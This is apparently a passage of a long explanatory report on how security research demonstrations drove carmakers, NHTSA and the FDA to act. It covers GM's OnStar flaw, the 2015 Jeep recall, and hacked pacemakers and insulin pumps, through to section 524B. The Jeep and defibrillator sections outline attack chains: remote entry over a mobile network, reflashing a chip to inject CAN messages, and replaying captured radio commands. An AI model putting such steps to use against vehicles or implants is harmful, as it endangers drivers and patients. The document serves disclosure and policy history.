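The researchers and their universities credit the papers with much more than the repair of one model. UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Win Test of Time Award* (2020) quotes Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego team, as saying that neither carmakers nor the US Department of Transportation had treated security as critical before the work, and that "all of that changed remarkably quickly as a result". After the second paper won a similar prize in 2025, White, in *Allen School and UCSD teams earn Test of Time award*, credited the research with leading to security teams at GM and other carmakers, guidelines for manufacturers, and a new research division for electronic systems at NHTSA.

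GM said it had changed its approach completely since Savage's team contacted it in 2010. Joe Buck, who worked on security for GM's self-driving cars, told The Parallax in about 2017 that the company had between 80 and 100 security staff, including a "red team" that attacked its systems to find weaknesses. He said the staff could stop the launch of a vehicle. Savage, who had little reason to flatter GM after the slow repair, named it as one of the more responsive carmakers.

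But "since 2010" includes other events that may have prompted the changes. In July 2015, two researchers publicly hacked a Jeep, which led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. Carmakers formed Auto-ISAC to share information about threats that August, and GM started paying outsiders to report flaws only in 2016. Both university articles announce prizes for the papers, and neither dates the changes nor cites a document in which GM or NHTSA says the research prompted them. Markey's findings also suggest that the industry as a whole did not act "quickly".

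*Secure Automotive Software*, by authors outside the two teams, says that attacks like these, along with other security concerns and wider problems in automotive software, helped motivate the security guidance that the engineering body SAE published in early 2016.

| Outcome | What happened | Time since the private warning |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | GM worked on the flaw in private, then discussed it with reporters after *60 Minutes* | About a year in private, almost five in public |
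| Block | GM and Verizon restricted OnStar's internet connections, but the block failed | About a year |
| Repair | GM updated the cars over the air | Between four and a half and five years |
| Rule | SAE and NHTSA published guidance that did not bind carmakers; binding rules came later | About six years for the guidance |
| Redesign | GM explored replacing the CAN bus with a network that can encrypt messages | About seven years, and still exploratory |

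Koscher said in 2020 that carmakers were applying lessons from the research to the new models they were producing. This helps people who buy those models, but not those who still drive older cars.

By 2015, after watching GM fail to fix its cars for almost five years, he had changed his mind about secrecy and told reporters that going public was the better way to get a car fixed. Publicity in 2010 would not have given GM its suppliers' code or the ability to update cars over the air, but it might have pushed the company to call the cars in to dealers. Dealers could already install newer versions of OnStar, although it isn't clear whether they could have installed corrected software on the 2009 units.

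## How did the 2015 Jeep hack lead to a recall within three days?

On 21 July 2015, *Wired* magazine reported that two researchers had taken control of a Jeep while one of the magazine's reporters was driving it on a highway. Two days later the Jeep's maker, FCA US, the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, filed a **recall** of about 1.4 million vehicles, and it announced the recall the next day. A recall is a campaign, supervised by a regulator, to repair or replace products already sold.

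GM had needed almost five years to repair a similar flaw. FCA US moved faster mainly because it had known about its flaw for 18 months and had released an update five days before the article. But it had planned to offer that update without a recall, and it issued a recall only after the regulator, NHTSA, asked it to.

### From the phone network to the brakes

Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, of the security firm IOActive, took control of a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape in 2013 with a laptop plugged into each car. Toyota replied that it was focused on stopping wireless attacks from outside the vehicle. Miller told Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* that after Toyota's response, "we figured we'd have to show them you can do it remotely".

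Valasek and Miller compared the internal networks of many cars and chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which had several wireless connections, a simple network, and steering and brakes that computers could operate. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015) explains how they got from the phone network to those controls.

The Jeep's touchscreen radio, a Harman product called Uconnect, had its own connection to the Sprint mobile network. The researchers assumed that Sprint blocked its customers' devices from contacting each other, so they bought second-hand miniature phone masts to get around the restriction. There was no restriction, and Valasek could connect from Pittsburgh to the Jeep in St. Louis using an ordinary device on Sprint's network.

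The radio accepted the connection because it had an open port, a numbered channel on which a program listens. The port led to a service that the radio's own programs used to send each other instructions. The service required no password and would run any command it received, so the researchers needed only four lines of code to control the radio.

The researchers still couldn't control the car, because the radio's main chip couldn't send messages on the CAN bus. A second chip could, and the main chip could install new software on it. They replaced the second chip's software with a modified version that passed on their messages. The radio was connected to both of the Jeep's CAN buses, so they could now send messages to every control unit in the car.

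Some commands worked only at low speed. The researchers could operate the turn signals and door locks, or make the dashboard show a false engine speed, by imitating the ordinary messages that control units exchange. The more dangerous commands relied on diagnostic messages, which normally come from a mechanic's equipment and which most units ignore when the car is going faster than 5 to 10 miles an hour. Below that speed the researchers could cut the engine, disable the brakes and turn the steering wheel. They noted that an attacker who could fake the speed reading might get around the limit, but they didn't claim to have done it. They put little effort into this part of the work, so a determined attacker could probably have done more.

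*Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015) quotes *Wired* reporter Andy Greenberg's account. On the highway, the researchers interfered with the dashboard and the transmission. After a near miss with a truck, Greenberg rolled the Jeep down an exit ramp, got it moving again by switching the ignition off and on, and continued the tests in an empty lot. PBS News Hour introduced its interview with Greenberg by saying that the researchers had killed the engine on the highway, but he wrote that they could fully kill it only at lower speeds.

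### How many vehicles were vulnerable?

Valasek and Miller estimated the number by scanning Sprint's network for radios with the open service. One session found 2,695 vehicles, with only 21 duplicates. They used a method that biologists use to count animals. If a scan had covered nearly all the vulnerable vehicles, the same ones would keep turning up, so a small number of repeats implies a large population. With slight adjustments for small samples, the calculation is:

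estimated total = (2,694 × 2,694) / 19 ≈ 382,000, give or take 89,000

That gives a range of 292,000 to 471,000 vehicles. The press mostly repeated the top figure, and FCA US at first said it would contact the owners of 471,000 vehicles (Krisher, 2015, *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles to prevent hacking*). The recall covered about three times as many. The researchers conceded that their estimate was "a bit low" and that their scan didn't quite fit the method's assumptions. One likely reason is that the method assumes every vehicle is equally easy to find. A car that spends all day on the road turns up in scans more often than one that sits in a garage, and the extra repeats lower the estimate.

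### What FCA US did before and after the article

FCA US (2015) gave NHTSA a chronology with its recall report. The table combines it with the researchers' own timeline and NHTSA's records.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Outside testers find the open port, and the radio's supplier starts work on a fix |
| July 2014 | The supplier's fix goes into newly built 2015 models |
| October 2014 | Miller and Valasek tell FCA US about the open service |
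| March 2015 | They report that they can send CAN messages and plan to present their work in August |
| May 2015 | They report that the attack works over the mobile network |
| 14 July 2015 | An FCA US committee approves free updates for owners, without a recall |
| 15 July | FCA US tells NHTSA about its plan |
| 16 July | FCA US releases the update |
| 20 July | NHTSA receives the researchers' report |
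| 21 July | *Wired* publishes its article, and NHTSA asks for a recall |
| 22–23 July | Sprint tests a block on the open port and then applies it nationwide |
| 23 July | FCA US files the recall |

FCA US had been protecting new buyers for a year before it offered anything to existing owners. The change in production was also gradual. FCA US counted 2013 and 2014 models as suspect if it had built them any time up to December 2014, five months after the first fix went into 2015 models. The recall also covered 2015 models, some built as late as July 2015.

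Under US vehicle law, a **safety defect** is a flaw that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. According to Claims Journal, a maker that discovers one must notify NHTSA within five days and then recall the product. FCA US waited 18 months because, it said, it was working on a fix and didn't consider the flaw a safety defect.

FCA US says it contacted NHTSA in July after the researchers told it they planned to publicise the flaw at the Black Hat conference. This is unusually direct evidence that a planned demonstration made a company act. But the researchers say they had announced the talk in March, so FCA US still waited about four months, until three weeks before the conference. A spokesman said the company had not known the "precise means" of the attack until July. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' reports in March and May, unless he meant the full written method, which they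 sent in July.

FCA US (2015) released the update quietly, with a press release on 16 July that compared it to smartphone updates and said it also included improvements for customers' "convenience and enjoyment". The release mentioned a "potential risk of unauthorized and unlawful access" but did not say that a stranger could disable the brakes from another city. Owners had to copy the update onto a USB drive themselves or go to a dealer, though FCA US planned to send them letters and emails about its importance.

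NHTSA requested a recall the day the article was published. In its chronology, FCA US complained that NHTSA did so even though nobody had reported an attack and Sprint had closed the long-range route. However, by the company's own dates, Sprint finished that work two days after the request.

On 23 July the same committee decided that the flaw was not a defect under the Motor Vehicle Safety Act, but that FCA US would recall the vehicles anyway. FCA US's *Statement* (2015) the next day said that no defect had been found, and hinted that unauthorised remote manipulation was a crime. Yet the letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, said the company "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety, exists". This is standard wording for recall letters, so it probably doesn't mean the company had changed its mind.

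In the recall filing, FCA US also played down the danger. A later version, the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2017), kept the claim that an attack required physical access to one of the vehicles. The researchers needed a Jeep of their own to develop the attack, but could then have used it on other people's vehicles without touching them.

### Did the repair reach the cars?

Sprint's block protected most owners before they had heard of it. ICS-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, a US government advisory, confirmed that attackers could no longer reach the cars from a distance, though the radios remained vulnerable until owners installed the update. FCA US said an attacker would have to be within about 30 metres, and that only the 3 per cent of owners who subscribed to the car's Wi-Fi hotspot were at risk. Valasek and Miller added that an attacker with a miniature phone mast could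 also get in at close range. According to the recall summary on *Jeep Recall R40*, the block may not have covered every vehicle.

FCA US mailed USB drives to owners from late August 2015. (ICS-CERT's advice to the same owners included not putting USB drives of unknown origin into their cars.) The progress figures come from FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017):

| Date of report | Vehicles "remedied" | Share of the recall |
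|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 | 99% |

NHTSA's definition of "remedied" includes vehicles that received the update because of the recall, vehicles that a dealer inspected and found not to need it, and vehicles returned to inventory. A car whose owner had already installed the July update could reasonably be counted among those that didn't need it, since it was already safe.

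The quarterly report doesn't explain how FCA US counted owners who used the USB drive at home. The company's instructions to dealers, *Safety Recall R40*, relied on dealers' claims to record completed work, and an owner who updated the radio at home had no reason to visit a dealer. The report also doesn't explain why the total rose by 225,000 in the autumn of 2016 after rising by only 76,000 in the previous quarter. The true share of updated radios could therefore differ somewhat from 99 per cent.

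Even so, these figures are far better than anything available for GM's repair of the Impala.

On 24 July NHTSA opened a query into whether the repair worked and whether other vehicles had the same flaw. On 3 August FCA US confirmed that certain Jeep Renegades left out of the recall also had the vulnerable radio. FCA US (2015) reported this to NHTSA in a second chronology. The second recall covered 7,810 vehicles.

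In September NHTSA (2015) sent FCA US a long list of questions about every security test on the vehicles before and after production began, the company's methods of detecting an attack, and how the radio verified that an update was genuine. FCA US could have been fined up to $7,000 a day for refusing to answer. GM, which had not issued a recall, faced no comparable public inquiry into its repair.

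NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) closed the query in January and concluded that the remedies appeared to have removed the vulnerabilities. Investigators had reviewed 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking or theft, 26 of them filed after the *Wired* article. Most concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning. Three owners reported stalled engines and one a sudden acceleration, but NHTSA could not confirm hacking in any of the 30 cases. This doesn't rule out an attack, especially as it isn't clear that the cars recorded intrusions. NHTSA also found that the units Harman had sold to other carmakers were not vulnerable, as SC Magazine (2016) reported.

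### Did FCA US give in because it was already in trouble?

FCA US had other reasons to cooperate with NHTSA that week. Scientific American reported that the company was already in trouble for mishandling 23 earlier recalls, which covered more than 11 million vehicles. On 26 July, three days after filing the Jeep recall, FCA US (2015) accepted a settlement over those earlier recalls and said it was intent on rebuilding its relationship with NHTSA. The settlement included a $105 million penalty, the largest NHTSA had ever imposed.

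The threat of penalties can't by itself explain why the company changed its plan. It may have made the company willing to agree to almost anything NHTSA asked, with the hack getting the credit. But FCA US's *Statement* (2015) of 19 May shows that NHTSA was already scrutinising the earlier recalls two months before the article. The company was under much the same pressure on 14 July, when its committee chose free updates without a recall. In the following week, NHTSA received the researchers' report, *Wired* published its article, and NHTSA asked for the recall.

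The penalties better explain why FCA US agreed to the recall within two days while insisting that it had no legal duty to. The company had no complaints, injuries or warranty claims related to the flaw, so a carmaker with a better record might have refused and made NHTSA argue that the law required a recall. FCA US would have had to begin that dispute just before settling another one with the agency.

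NHTSA was also under pressure. Claims Journal reports that a government inspector had criticised it for being slow on ordinary recalls, and that the Senate had made extra money conditional on improvements. It may have been more willing to demand a recall in 2015 than in 2010, when the university researchers told it about GM's cars.

There is some documentary evidence that the demonstration itself prompted NHTSA to act. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), which opened the query, records that security experts had "publicly demonstrated" the attack and had submitted their report on 20 July. This is stronger evidence than timing alone, but it explains only the query, not the recall request three days earlier. It also doesn't separate the effect of the *Wired* article from that of the technical report. NHTSA might have requested a recall because of the report even if *Wired* had published nothing.

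### Why did the Jeep succeed where earlier demonstrations had not?

The two university papers, the *60 Minutes* segment about GM's Impala, and Miller and Valasek's own 2013 work did not lead to recalls. The table compares all four.

| | University papers, 2010–2011 | Prius and Escape, 2013 | *60 Minutes*, February 2015 | Jeep, July 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the public know the brand? | No | Yes | Hidden on air, but the press identified it | Yes |
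| Could the attack work from far away? | Not in the 2010 paper; by phone call in 2011 | No | Yes, by phone call | Yes, over Sprint's network |
| Setting | Researchers' own tests | Reporter at the wheel | Reporter on a course with traffic cones | Reporter on a public highway, then an empty lot |
| Did the researchers publish the method in detail? | No | Yes | No | Yes, at a conference in August, after warning the maker in March |
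| Was an update ready? | No | Toyota said its systems were secure | GM said it had a solution | Yes, released five days earlier |
| Recall? | No | No | No | Yes, two days later |

The 2013 hack had nearly everything the Jeep hack had, except that it wasn't remote. The public knew the brands, a reporter had been in the driving seat, and the researchers published the exact messages they had used. But carmakers could answer that the attacker had to be plugged into the car, and no recall followed. This suggests that an attack had to be remote to force a recall. Being remote wasn't enough, though, since the 2011 attack worked by phone call and led to no recall either.

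Naming the brand may have helped bring about the quick Jeep recall, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. GM was slow to act while its name was secret, but no recall followed even after reporters identified the Impala. By then, though, GM had largely finished its repair, so NHTSA had less reason to ask for one. Reports rose after the *Wired* article, which shows that owners respond when they learn that their own car is affected. But NHTSA asked for the Jeep recall on the day the article was published, before many owners could have complained, so complaints did not prompt it.

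There's little evidence that the highway mattered to the regulator. NHTSA's recall documents refer to a public demonstration and a technical report, but not to where the test took place. The highway made the article more frightening and led critics to call the test reckless. But a television reporter had already driven an Impala without working brakes, and that had not led to a recall.

The announced publication date is the best-supported explanation, at least for what FCA US did before the article. The company said it went to NHTSA because of the planned talk, and Miller told Scientific American that the conference was why events were coming to a head. GM's researchers, by contrast, never set a date for revealing the car and the method. Harman had been working on an update since January 2014, so the date at most hurried FCA US into offering it to existing owners.

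The recall could be so quick because FCA US had already finished the update. GM had no fix ready in 2010, so even a determined regulator would have had to wait. But GM said it had a solution by February 2015, and NHTSA did not ask it for a recall then. This may be partly because GM could update its cars over the air, without involving their owners. FCA US's update came on a USB drive that somebody had to plug into each of 1.4 million vehicles, so it needed the letters to owners, free help from dealers and quarterly counts of repaired vehicles that come with a recall.

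## How did hacked pacemakers and insulin pumps change what the FDA requires?

Researchers showed in 2008 that a radio transmitter could switch off the life-saving functions of an implanted heart device. US law did not specifically require makers to secure such devices until December 2022. In between, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States, published advice, warned hospitals and patients about particular products, and approved a software update for 465,000 pacemakers. Documents show that the demonstrations prompted the first of these steps, and this evidence is clearer than it is for the grid or cars. The demonstrations probably did less to bring about the law.

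### A defibrillator on a laboratory bench

A surgeon places an **implantable defibrillator** under the skin below the collarbone and runs wires from it to the heart. The device delivers a strong shock if the heartbeat becomes dangerously irregular, and many models also work as pacemakers, which send small, regular pulses. Doctors change its settings with a **programmer**, a computer with a radio wand that they hold close to the patient's chest.

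Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008), in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, tested a Medtronic defibrillator that had been on sale since 2003. The team included the computer scientist Kevin Fu, Tadayoshi Kohno, who later led the University of Washington's car research, and a cardiologist who had hundreds of patients with such devices. They recorded the signals between the defibrillator and its programmer using an oscilloscope and a software radio (a general-purpose radio controlled from a computer). The signals were unencrypted, so the recordings revealed the patient's name, date of birth and medical history, all invented for the test, as well as live heart readings.

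The team then switched the programmer off and played back its recorded commands. They didn't try to time the commands properly, so they repeated each recording until it worked. Changing the patient's name took about ten tries. After 24 tries they had turned off all the treatments the device was set to give. They also triggered a test shock of about 138 volts in at least three of 30 attempts. Surgeons use this shock to provoke a dangerous rhythm and check that the defibrillator corrects it. The programmer's software makes it hard to send the shock while treatments are off, but the defibrillator itself didn't check, so the team could trigger the shock with treatments off.

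The team worked within several centimetres of the device and didn't try to extend the range. They never tested a device inside a person. They suspected that an attacker could drain the battery by keeping the radio busy, but they didn't measure this.

Security is hard to add to an implant. If the implant required a password, an unconscious patient could die because the ambulance crew didn't know it, and encryption uses power from a battery that only surgery can replace. Halperin and colleagues therefore built three prototype defences that ran on energy from the incoming radio signal. The first buzzed whenever someone contacted the implant by radio. They tested it between bacon and ground beef and could hear it from a metre away.

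The second checked that the caller was a genuine programmer. Each implant has a serial number, I, and its own secret key, K, which any programmer can calculate from a master key:

K = f(master key, I)

R = RC5(K, N)

The implant sends I and a random number N. The programmer calculates K, encrypts N with the RC5 cipher, and returns the result, R. The implant does the same calculation and accepts commands only if the answers match. As with the redesigned door lock, an old recording won't work if N changes each time, though the prototype used a fixed N for simplicity. Every hospital and ambulance would need equipment containing the master key, and anyone who extracted it could control every implant. The team did not solve this problem.

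In the third defence, the implant sent a key as a sound that a microphone could pick up only while touching the patient's skin. Halperin and colleagues presented all three defences as starting points for device makers, not finished designs.

The study received press coverage but seems to have had little effect on how the FDA worked. Makers have to send the FDA annual reports on approved devices, including any defects described in the scientific literature. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, checked the reports on this defibrillator from 2008 to 2011 and found that none mentioned the study (*Medical Devices*, 2012).

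### Insulin pumps on stage

An insulin pump, worn outside the body, delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin. In August 2011, Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, told the Black Hat conference that he had hacked his own pump. He could make it respond to a stranger's remote control by using a USB radio device that anyone could buy on eBay. He estimated that an attacker would need to be within a couple of hundred feet (Robertson, 2011, *Insulin pumps, monitors vulnerable to hacking*). He also made two blood-sugar monitors repeat old readings, which could lead a patient to take the wrong dose.

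He withheld the makers' names, partly out of fear for his own safety, and planned to contact the companies after the talk, although coordinated disclosure usually means telling them first. The Department of Homeland Security then introduced him to the pump's maker, but he said the company did not answer his calls and emails. Three weeks after the talk, he publicly named the company, Medtronic, to put pressure on it.

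Medtronic would not discuss its dealings with Radcliffe and called the risk "extremely low". It had told users they could protect themselves by turning off the pump's wireless function. Robertson (2011), in *Insulin pump maker identified after hacking talk*, reported Radcliffe's reply that nobody could turn off the radio link he had used. Medtronic's public relations department finally contacted him after a reporter asked about the matter.

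Barnaby Jack, a researcher at the security company McAfee, extended the attack that October. CSO Online's *Lethal medical device hack taken to next level* (2011) reported that he could control a pump without first knowing its identification number, which Radcliffe had needed. The Washington Times (2011) gave his range as up to 300 feet. At a conference in San Francisco in early 2012, he made a Medtronic pump deliver a lethal dose to a mannequin. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Hack Attacks* (2012), the equipment included a six-foot high-gain antenna that would have been hard to use unnoticed, though McAfee said a determined attacker could hide or shrink it.

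Jack moved to the security firm IOActive and began working on heart implants. In Melbourne in October 2012, he showed a video in which he used a laptop to trigger 830-volt shocks. iTnews' *Hacked terminals capable of causing pacemaker deaths* put the range at 30 feet, while Kirk (2012), in *Pacemaker hack can deliver deadly 830-volt jolt*, put it at up to 50. Both headlines misleadingly refer to a pacemaker. In IOActive's *Broken Hearts* (2013), Jack explained that only a defibrillator can deliver a high-voltage shock, and he put the reliable range at about 50 feet with a standard antenna.

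In four years the demonstrated range had grown from a few centimetres to about 15 metres. This was partly due to Jack's skill, but also because the FDA had, from 2006, approved implants with longer-range radios that let doctors and bedside monitors communicate with them across a room. Jack's heart implant research was harder to check than the 2008 study because he refused to release the video, which he said might identify the maker, and he died in July 2013, shortly before he was due to present the work at Black Hat.

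### From the stage to the FDA

In August 2011, after Radcliffe's talk, Anna Eshoo and Edward Markey, both members of Congress, asked GAO to examine how the government was handling the risk. A third member, Donna Edwards, joined the request, and GAO began work that month. Their staff wrote in *GAO Medical Implants Backgrounder* (2012) that the members requested the audit after experts showed that hackers could break into certain devices.

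GAO examined the FDA's 2001 review of the hacked defibrillator and its 2006 review of the hacked insulin pump. Reviewers had considered accidents, such as interference from nearby radio signals, but not deliberate attacks. FDA officials said they had not thought such attacks realistic at the time. They compared the problem to the misuse of a scalpel, which a criminal could use as a weapon whatever the agency did. The FDA also did not consider deliberate attacks when it reviewed another defibrillator in 2012.

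FDA officials told GAO that the researchers' demonstrations had shown such attacks were possible, and they promised to consider them in future reviews. Makers also said the demonstrations had changed how they tested their products, and one was adding stronger security to its designs. These are the participants' own accounts, and a company has reason to tell an auditor that it is improving. Still, the regulator, the makers and the members of Congress all named the demonstrations as a reason for acting, which is better evidence of their influence than the order of events alone.

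GAO recommended that the FDA make a plan to address device security before and after approval, and the FDA's parent department agreed. The FDA published draft advice to device makers in June 2013. The final version, published in October 2014, asked them to identify possible attacks while designing a device, limit access to trusted users, and describe their precautions when applying for approval.

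The FDA calls such a document **guidance**. It sets out what the agency expects but doesn't bind anyone. A company that ignores it may face awkward questions and delays, so it has some force with new products, but much less with products already in patients' bodies.

In January 2016 the FDA drafted a second guidance document, for devices already in use, and finalized it that December. It asked manufacturers to watch for new flaws, set up a way for researchers to report them, and fix dangerous ones within 60 days. In return, the FDA would not require some of the usual formal reports if nobody had been seriously hurt and the company had told customers promptly.

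### Three pumps that nobody could patch

The FDA warned about insulin and hospital pumps in these years, but it could do little for products that their makers had not designed to accept security updates.

In July 2015 the FDA urged hospitals to stop using Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump, which delivers drugs to patients in bed. Billy Rios, a security researcher, had reported that an attacker on the hospital's network could take control of the pump and change the dose. News reports described this as the first time the agency had told hospitals to abandon a device because of a security flaw, but Hospira had already stopped making the Symbiq for other reasons. Rios had also found serious flaws in Hospira's LifeCare pumps, but the FDA left those in use and told hospitals how to protect them.

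Radcliffe had a much better experience with the maker of his second pump. In April 2016, now working for the security company Rapid7, he told Animas, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, that its OneTouch Ping exchanged unencrypted messages with its remote control. An attacker nearby could imitate the remote and trigger a dose. In October, Radcliffe and Animas disclosed the flaw together, and the company wrote to about 114,000 patients in the United States and Canada. Patients could stop using the remote, limit the size of a dose, or set the pump to vibrate before delivering one. None of these measures changed the pump's software, so the flaw remained.

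Medtronic's older pumps stayed in use until June 2019, when the FDA announced a recall of the MiniMed 508 and several Paradigm models. The company could not update them adequately, so it offered replacements to the roughly 4,000 US patients it had identified. The recall came eight years after Radcliffe named Medtronic. By then, Rios and his colleague Jonathan Butts had added pressure by reporting the flaws again and building a phone app that could give or withhold insulin, which they showed to FDA officials shortly before the recall.

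Some patients didn't want a replacement. Hobbyists had used the same weakness to connect old Medtronic pumps to homemade software that adjusted insulin automatically, and these pumps had become sought after.

### St. Jude and the short sellers

The security company MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and took them to the investment firm Muddy Waters instead of reporting them to St. Jude. Muddy Waters sold St. Jude shares short, a bet that makes money if the price falls, and published a report on the flaws in August 2016. MedSec was to receive part of the profit.

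The report described how an attacker might crash the implants or drain their batteries. Fu, by then at the University of Michigan, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Expert Questions Claim That St. Jude Pacemaker Was Hacked* that the evidence didn't prove that hackers could crash a device. He added that he wasn't calling the report false. St. Jude denied the claims and sued for defamation. The FDA and the Department of Homeland Security began an investigation.

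In January 2017, days after Abbott completed its purchase of St. Jude, St. Jude released its first update, which installed automatically on the bedside transmitter that sends readings from the implant to the doctor. The FDA now confirmed that an attacker could have altered a transmitter to drain an implant's battery or cause wrong pacing or shocks. Medicare Web's *FDA approves cybersecurity patch for vulnerable pacemakers* (2017) noted that the FDA criticised the company in April over the security of its devices. The agency's warning letter said that St. Jude had commissioned an outside security assessment in 2014 and had not properly acted on the findings.

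The pacemakers themselves needed new **firmware**, the software built into a device. The FDA approved the update on 23 August 2017, and pacemakers manufactured from 28 August came with it installed. An updated pacemaker rejected commands from equipment that could not prove it was authorised. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), a government advisory, credits MedSec with finding the flaws that the update addressed.

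The other 465,000 in the United States were already in patients. Each patient had to visit a clinic for a procedure of about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a basic backup mode. In FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017), the agency gave failure rates from the company's earlier updates. If they held for this one and every patient had it, the results would be:

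| Possible failure | Rate | Expected cases among 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The update fails and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | about 750 |
| The pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working altogether | 0.003% | about 14 |

A patient who depends on a pacemaker for every heartbeat could reasonably hesitate to get the update, which carried a small, measured risk. According to HCPLive, the FDA knew of no patient harmed by an attack on these devices, so nobody could measure that risk. The FDA advised against removing the pacemakers and left the decision on updating to patients and their doctors.

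The FDA called the update a recall, but its notices didn't come with running totals like those FCA US had to file for the Jeep, so it's hard to establish how many patients received the update. A low share might not mean the campaign failed, if doctors judged that some patients were safer without it.

The Muddy Waters report very probably forced St. Jude's security updates. The company had known of security problems since 2014 but released the updates only after the report and the investigation that followed. Abbott's takeover and the FDA's warning letter added pressure, although the first update might have been under way before Abbott took charge. The report cannot have prompted the FDA's advice on devices already in use, because the agency had published a draft of that advice seven months earlier.

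MedSec's method also had a drawback that Halperin's and Radcliffe's did not. Patients learned of the flaws before any fix existed, from people who would earn more if the news frightened investors. This financial interest gave St. Jude an easy reason to dismiss the claims and independent specialists a good reason to doubt them.

### What section 524B demands

Congress turned the FDA's main expectations into law in December 2022, by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It applies to a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company that wants to sell one must now:

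- give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure;
- design and maintain the device so as to give reasonable assurance that it is secure, and provide updates, including urgent ones for critical flaws;
- supply a **software bill of materials**, a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software in the device.

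Companies may depart from FDA guidance, but breaking these rules is a prohibited act under the law (MedDeviceGuide, 2026). From October 2023, the FDA could refuse to accept applications that lacked the required information.

A maker applying today with a defibrillator like the one from 2008, which communicated only with a wand held close to the chest, would probably have to comply with the requirements for cyber devices. The definition of a cyber device includes the ability to connect to the internet, which FDA guidance issued in June 2025 interprets very broadly to include short-range radio and magnetic links.

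The FDA has rewritten its advice for new devices several times:

| Date | Document | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Guidance for new devices | First advice on designing against attacks |
| December 2016 | Guidance for devices in use | How to monitor and fix flaws after sale |
| September 2023 | New version of the 2014 guidance | Much more detailed advice on design and testing |
| June 2025 | Revision | Explains how to comply with section 524B |
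| February 2026 | Revision | Matches the wording to new quality-control rules |

The current version of the FDA's guidance is *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), dated 3 February. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the FDA issued it under a procedure for minor changes and clarifications. Its recommendations are still nonbinding, but the section 524B duties behind them are binding.

Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) discusses how the government has also pursued medical device makers over security under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold federal agencies systems with security flaws. Illumina denied the allegations.

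Section 524B has a large gap because it applies only when a maker seeks FDA approval. A pacemaker implanted in 2018 can stay in place for a decade, and its maker doesn't have to meet the new standard unless the maker applies to the FDA again, for example to make a significant change. The standard will therefore cover the devices in use only gradually, as old ones wear out and are replaced.

### Has an attacker ever hurt a patient?

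Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of an attacker injuring a patient by taking over an implant or insulin pump. Halperin and colleagues knew of none in 2008, and GAO knew of none in 2012.

The lack of reported attacks is weak reassurance, because the FDA's system for collecting injury reports wasn't good at detecting them. It depends on hospitals, makers and patients noticing a problem and reporting it. GAO gave the example of a patient with chest pains and a racing heart, whose doctor might not think to mention that someone had recently reprogrammed the implant. The system had ten codes that could indicate a security problem, and by April 2012 nobody had used any of them for an implant or similar device. That might mean there were no attacks, or that doctors didn't recognise them.

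But it's hard to see who would gain from such attacks on a large scale. Attackers usually want money, and they can get more of it by locking a hospital's computers than by standing within 50 feet of one patient.

Attacks of that kind have harmed patients. In June 2024 criminals used **ransomware**, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, against Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. They didn't tamper with any medical device, but a year later one of the hospital trusts said a long wait for a test result during the attack had contributed to a patient's death.

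### Why did it take fourteen years?

One reason is that the FDA could publish advice by itself, but only Congress could create a specific legal duty. The agency could already act under its general safety and quality rules, as it did with St. Jude, but in 2018 it asked for explicit power to require manufacturers to make devices updatable and list their software components. Congress took more than four years to agree.

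Device makers had little reason to hurry. Their trade association said in 2011 that the risk of hacking was extraordinarily small, and with no known victims this was hard to refute. Fu told the American College of Cardiology that the organisations best able to improve security had the least incentive to do it. But in 2012 he also said that "the sky is not falling yet" and that there was time to reduce the risks.

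Experts also disagreed about the remedy. Some told GAO that encryption could drain an implant's battery faster, so patients would need surgery more often to replace it. Two security researchers thought newer technology could encrypt with less energy, and other experts said makers had chosen not to use it, partly because it might cost more.

Ransomware had made medical device security far more urgent by 2022. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts and locked some medical equipment that ran on Windows. Senators cited attacks on hospitals when they introduced the 2022 bill that became the basis of section 524B, and the bill had support from people who had previously shown little interest in pacemakers.

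The law's requirements appear to have two origins. A list of software components is most useful when a flaw appears in a common program that many manufacturers build into their products, as happened with WannaCry. It wouldn't have helped with Radcliffe's pump, where the flaw was in Medtronic's own radio system. The requirement for a coordinated disclosure procedure, however, directly addresses what happened to Radcliffe in 2011, when he reported a dangerous flaw and nobody at the company answered.

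## Why were hacked voting machines banned in some places and kept in others?

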